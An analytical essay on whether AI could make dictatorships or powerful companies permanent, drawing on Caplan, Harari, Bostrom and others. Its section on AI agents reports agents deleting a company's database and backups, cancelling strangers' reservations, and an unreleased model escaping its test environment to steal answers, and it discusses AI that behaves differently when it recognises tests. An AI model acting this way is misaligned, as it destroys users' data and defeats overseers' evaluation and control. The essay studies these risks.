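Lian's argument is strong today when a regime faces a crowd, but AI could weaken it well before robots replace soldiers. Suppose a dictator has 200,000 troops, of whom 20,000 would fire on any crowd. If he needs 100,000 to hold the capital, he has to rely on 80,000 who might refuse. If cameras and drones let 20,000 hold it, he can leave the rest in barracks. He would have to know which soldiers would fire, but software that monitors officials could monitor soldiers as well.

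There is little sign that any regime can yet use AI to replace the people it needs for a crackdown. The Chinese police forces that hired fewer officers after buying AI faced only small local protests, and Iran still needed large numbers of armed men for its crackdown in January 2026. The number of people a ruler needs is worth watching, because even a gradual fall would make refusals to follow orders less likely to stop him.

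### When the AI does not do as it is told

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari imagines an AI security system telling a dictator that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asking permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator always believes such warnings, the AI decides who may serve him and so controls him, but if he ignores them, he may die in a real coup. Dictators have had the same problem with human spy chiefs, but they can at least question a spy chief's motives, whereas they may have no idea why an AI reached its conclusion.

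The warning in Harari's story could also come from an engineer who altered the data, or from an honest mistake, so the story does not require an AI that wants power. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues more broadly that states lose control when they build autonomous AI into their basic work, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies. Veitch goes too far in thinking that law cannot control such systems at all. In June 2026, for instance, a German court held Google responsible for its AI search summaries. But a judgment comes after the event, and neither courts nor secret police can make software obey by punishing it.

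Existing agents sometimes disregard what their users want. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes three cases from 2026 in which an agent pursued its assigned task by means that nobody had approved. One agent had trouble with a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its isolated environment and into another company's systems to steal the answers.

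A ruler who relies on AI agents still faces a principal–agent problem, though its causes differ from those in a ministry. An AI agent has no family to feed or career to protect, so the ruler need not worry that it will sell the state's petrol. But it may meet its target without doing what he wanted, like the factory manager who met his target in roubles by raising the price of his engines. A ruler can test an AI thousands of times before he relies on it, which he cannot do with a general. He learns less from these tests if the AI can recognise them and behaves differently afterwards.

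Copies of one model are also likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 1% chance of badly misreading an order. The ruler can expect about ten mistakes, and the other officials may notice them. If he instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI that all read the order the same way, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all of them do. Replacing officials with AI could make a government more obedient most of the time but expose it to rare, very large failures.

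Unreliable AI is a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse wrongful orders, because its errors need not have anything to do with whether an order is wrong. An agent that misreads instructions is as likely to disrupt a vaccination campaign as a massacre. Developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects and governments to set and enforce rules for its legitimate use. In a democracy, legislators and courts could require that a system be trained to refuse unlawful orders before the army buys it, but a dictator who controls the training would have good reason to omit this.

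## Whether inefficient control protects against permanent AI-backed rule

A dictator who replaced his officials and soldiers with AI might still govern badly, and it is tempting to find this reassuring. The argument goes like this:

1. Past dictatorships were bad at steering.
2. They were bad at it because so few people held so much power.
3. A ruler backed by AI would hold even more power, so he would be bad at it too.
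4. Fears that such a ruler could dominate a country or the world for centuries are therefore overstated.

Many dictatorships were bad at achieving their goals, but Singapore's leaders, and China's after 1978, got much of what they wanted. Results under unchecked rulers vary widely, and lasting domination might need only one unusually able ruler, so a poor average offers little protection.

Concentrated power also explains only some of the failures. Chinese officials made up harvest figures because they feared Mao, and rulers who feared coups put poor officers in command of armies. But Soviet factories wasted supplies largely because the state owned the factories and would bail them out. A dictator can avoid that waste by leaving markets alone.

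AI could reduce some of the failures that concentrated power does cause. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, von Knebel (2026) argues that AI could fix autocrats' weakness at processing information. AI would do less about a ruler who is wrong and whom nobody can overrule. Mao's defence minister told him about the famine in July 1959. An AI adviser could have done the same, but Mao could have switched it off.

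Even if the three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises concern how well a ruler can steer people and technology, but the fear is that the ruler will stay in power.

### How North Korea's rulers have lasted

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A famine in the 1990s killed several hundred thousand people or more, out of a population of a little over 20 million. South Korea's central bank estimated that in 2023 the average North Korean's income was about a thirtieth of the average South Korean's.

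North Korea's government has not managed to abolish street trading. In November 2009 it replaced the currency and limited how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out many private traders' savings. Prices soared, food disappeared from the markets, and within months the government let the traders reopen. Yet when Kim Jong Il died in 2011, his son took over without any visible challenge.

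To stay in power, the Kims have to feed the army and the capital, keep officers from conspiring, and stop everyone else from organising. They can do this even with unproductive farms. If AI took over some of the guarding and watching, they would need to keep fewer people loyal.

North Korea also has help from China, which accounts for nearly all its trade and does not want the regime to collapse. This one case shows that a badly run regime can last for generations, but not how often this happens.

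### Successors and rivals

"The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines why totalitarian regimes end. Caplan rejects the idea that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because they had become unworkable. He argues that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler's regime faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because it lost a war that his own generals had been reluctant to risk.

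Caplan sees succession as the weak point. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect gave farming back to private households. Gorbachev lost control of his modest reforms, which ended the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks it would have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for leader.

Suppose each leader rules for 25 years, and each new one has a 90% chance of keeping the system as it is. A thousand years would include about 40 successions, so the chance that the system survives them all is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the regime would have to choose the right successor more than 98% of the time.

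Caplan thinks successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to travel and notice this. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. If it starts out equal to a rival but grows by 1% a year while the rival grows by 3%, after a century it will have a seventh of the rival's income. Caplan expects that the rival could eventually remove the regime at little risk.

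Without the rival, the same regime would be 2.7 times richer than a century earlier, and its leaders might be proud of that. This is why Caplan considers a totalitarian world government the worst case. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would never see a better system. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

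Two cases suggest that foreign rivals matter less than Caplan thinks. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so its neighbours cannot remove its government without serious risk, however far it falls behind. The Chinese state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC but collapsed about 15 years later. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, his court fought over the succession, and revolts broke out the next year. According to the historian Sima Qian, the first rebels were conscripts delayed by floods, who had little to lose because the penalty for arriving late was death. A government without foreign rivals can still fall to its own subjects, at least while it needs them as soldiers.

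Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance of forming. He admits they are guesswork, but they show that his worry depends almost entirely on countries merging.

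### Could AI preserve a ruler's goals?

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian regimes last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worried more about technologies that would help with succession, such as brain scans that could identify secret sceptics within the party or drugs that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

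AI might solve the succession problem more directly. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could put an AI in charge of his army and police and direct it to pursue his goals after his death. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do any mental work a person can do would make lock-in possible, which means preserving a detailed set of goals, and running institutions that pursue them, for millions of years.

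Part of their case is that digital information can survive almost unchanged. Suppose each copy of a file that records the AI's goals has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy has a 37% chance of lasting a century. But if the regime keeps eleven copies, compares them every year and replaces any that differ from the majority, it loses the original only if at least six are corrupted in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about one in two billion a year. Sabotage could corrupt them all at once, so the regime would also have to guard them.

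Preserving the words of a goal does not settle what they mean in new circumstances. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection has had the same wording since 1868, but the Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages in 1896 and banned segregated schools in 1954. Finnveden and his co-authors propose preserving whole AI minds as well as texts. When a new question about the goal came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask what it thought.

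This works only if the original AI has the goals the ruler intended. Developers cannot yet ensure that, and models sometimes carry out their tasks in ways that nobody approved. A ruler who locked in an AI today might preserve unintended goals, which could be as bad for everyone else as preserving his real aims.

### Can anyone hold a society still?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could be permanent. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* (2022), he argues that people evolve as long as they reproduce. Over thousands of generations, traits that help people resist their rulers would spread, and the rulers' descendants would drift from the founder's values.

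Miller thinks an AI ruler would face a dilemma. If it never changed, its subjects would eventually find a weakness, just as gazelles would learn to escape a cheetah that could not adapt. If it kept adapting, its goals would also change, so the original regime would not last.

An AI might avoid the dilemma by changing its methods while keeping its goals. A chess program can learn new openings for years while its goal remains checkmate. An AI could also adapt much faster than people evolve, since a human generation takes about 25 years and a software update takes minutes. One person who replied to Miller pointed out that animals' bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, though cancer shows this control is imperfect.

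Miller also asks why a ruler with such capable AI would want to keep oppressed subjects when machines could do their work more cheaply. If he is right, the ruler's subjects might face a greater risk of extermination than of endless oppression.

Miller's argument is fairly convincing against rule that lasts forever. But he asks how oppression could last more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, and stable totalitarianism would be a disaster even if it lasted a small part of that time. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, says an oppressive regime can be an existential catastrophe even if it eventually ends, because people may no longer be able to build a good future afterwards.

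80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls Caplan's 5% much too high, but it treats his figure as an estimate of perpetual rule, when he meant rule lasting at least a thousand years. Spread evenly over ten centuries, 5% is about 0.5% a century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Little evidence supports either. 80,000 Hours' estimate is low partly because the organization expects people to resist, so it is not a reason to stop resisting.

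### Mistakes with dangerous technology

Bad decisions could shorten a dictator's rule and still harm everyone else. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes make other global risks worse because nobody wants to tell the ruler that a disaster is coming, though he grants that these regimes can respond powerfully to dangers they take seriously.

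A Soviet intelligence programme shows how false reports can become dangerous when a government has nuclear weapons. From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights on late at night in the British defence ministry. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. In November 1983 NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war.

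Democracies have nuclear false alarms too. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Nobody had a career reason to insist that the attack was real, and officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing, and stood down within minutes.

If a ruler had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe by mistake, he would have about a 39% chance of causing one within 50 years. An AI-backed ruler might have weapons that could kill more people than nuclear bombs, and software that told him what he wanted to hear. His regime might then be short-lived, but only because it had destroyed much of the world.

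### Companies and elected governments

Inefficient control offers protection while a regime still has competitors. 80,000 Hours notes that a totalitarian regime would have to gain control of much of the world before it could entrench itself there. A country whose officials hide bad news and whose most capable people stay out of government will find it harder to overtake better-run countries.

AI may weaken this protection. Von Knebel argues that rulers gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, and that sharing power then made democracies richer and better at winning wars. If AI does the fighting and working, dictatorships could match democracies without sharing power. This is a forecast, and von Knebel acknowledges that studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative.

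The organisation that pulls ahead also may not be a dictatorship. Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, imagines an American company that automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council and gives the company three of its nine seats. By 2035 the company's AI writes most of the council's proposals, evaluates them, and filters what the other members read, so the company's executives don't need to seize power openly, although they could.

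We can learn little from past dictatorships about how such a company would rise. It would have customers who could leave and competitors whose prices it could see, and it could hire the best engineers without fearing a coup. The problems common in dictatorships would be more likely to start after the company had taken power, when employees had reason to flatter its leaders and nobody outside could overrule them. By then, bad decisions might no longer threaten its power.

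Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which AI companies become part of the national security state and can punish whole countries by cutting off their access to AI. In this scenario, the elite no longer depends on other people's work, so it has no reason to pay for their schools. Carvalho considers this extreme outcome unlikely but thinks it is becoming more likely.

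The faster an AI company grows, the less time governments have to restrain it. No company earns even 1% of the world's income. One that reached 1% and then grew 10% a year faster than everyone else would need 48 years to earn more than the rest of the world combined, which would give governments plenty of time to tax it or break it up. If its income doubled each year relative to everyone else's, it would need only seven years. Hadshar grants that automating AI research may give the leader only a small advantage, and that nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, has a reason to resist. For now, governments can overrule AI companies, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026.

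### Would a global safety authority do any better?

People who worry about catastrophe sometimes propose giving more power to a central authority, and those proposals share the weaknesses of central control. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines someone discovering an easy way to destroy a city with materials found everywhere. He thinks more than one person in a million might use it whatever the punishment. To survive such a discovery, governments would need to stop nearly every attacker in advance, which he calls preventive policing. Other dangers, such as an arms race in which each country gains by striking first, would require effective global governance.

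Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1% of the world's output.

One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99% of them, 80 would get through. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all 8,000, it would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

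A dictator can manage with far less accurate surveillance than preventing disasters requires. He only has to frighten most people out of joining a plot, and his rule can survive an occasional bombing. Bostrom worries about the people whom fear does not stop. A worldwide surveillance system could therefore be good enough to keep a tyrant in power but not good enough to prevent the disasters it was built to prevent.

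A single authority would also lose the outside checks that expose mistakes. If one government had run both Sweden and the Soviet Union, the Swedish engineers who detected radiation from Chernobyl would have reported to the people who were hiding the accident. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not move to another country.

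The authority might not try to prevent disasters. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok points out that governments have kept wasteful farm subsidies for generations because a small, politically active group benefits. A state that could watch everyone might likewise use its power to protect itself, and might even start pandemics if they helped it stay in control. Tabarrok prefers defences that do not require surveillance, such as better vaccines and protective equipment. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could persuade people to accept a world government that later becomes totalitarian.

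Bostrom's defenders reply that he was analysing these measures, not recommending them. Bostrom writes that he says almost nothing about their downsides and that an overall judgment would have to include them. Defenders also argue that vaccines might come too late, since a weapon may need to work only once while a defence has to reach everyone. One critic of Tabarrok suggests that strict surveillance could be temporary and cover only particular dangerous activities, but a government with such powers may not want to give them up.

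The accuracy requirement is also easier to meet if attacks take time to prepare. If an attacker needs ten days, and the system has a 60% chance of noticing him each day, it will miss him only about once in 10,000 times. This assumes that the daily chances are independent, but someone who has found a way to fool the cameras one day can probably fool them the next.

Narrow international controls have a better record than attempts to direct whole societies. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and production of the main ones fell almost to zero. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising again. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions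 soon fell. The treaty worked without a world government, partly because the monitoring stations were in countries that China did not control.

An international authority for AI could follow this example. If training dangerous AI still required large data centres, inspectors from rival countries could check those, and the authority would not need to watch eight billion people. It should not own the most powerful AI itself, because whoever captured the authority would then gain the advantage people fear. A single world developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety, as Hadshar notes, but competing to become that developer could lead to greater risk-taking. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the danger, but is unsure how to weigh the benefits against it.

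Inspection would become much harder if better methods let people train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers. Inspectors would then have to search offices and homes, and their problem would begin to resemble the one Bostrom's panopticon was meant to solve.
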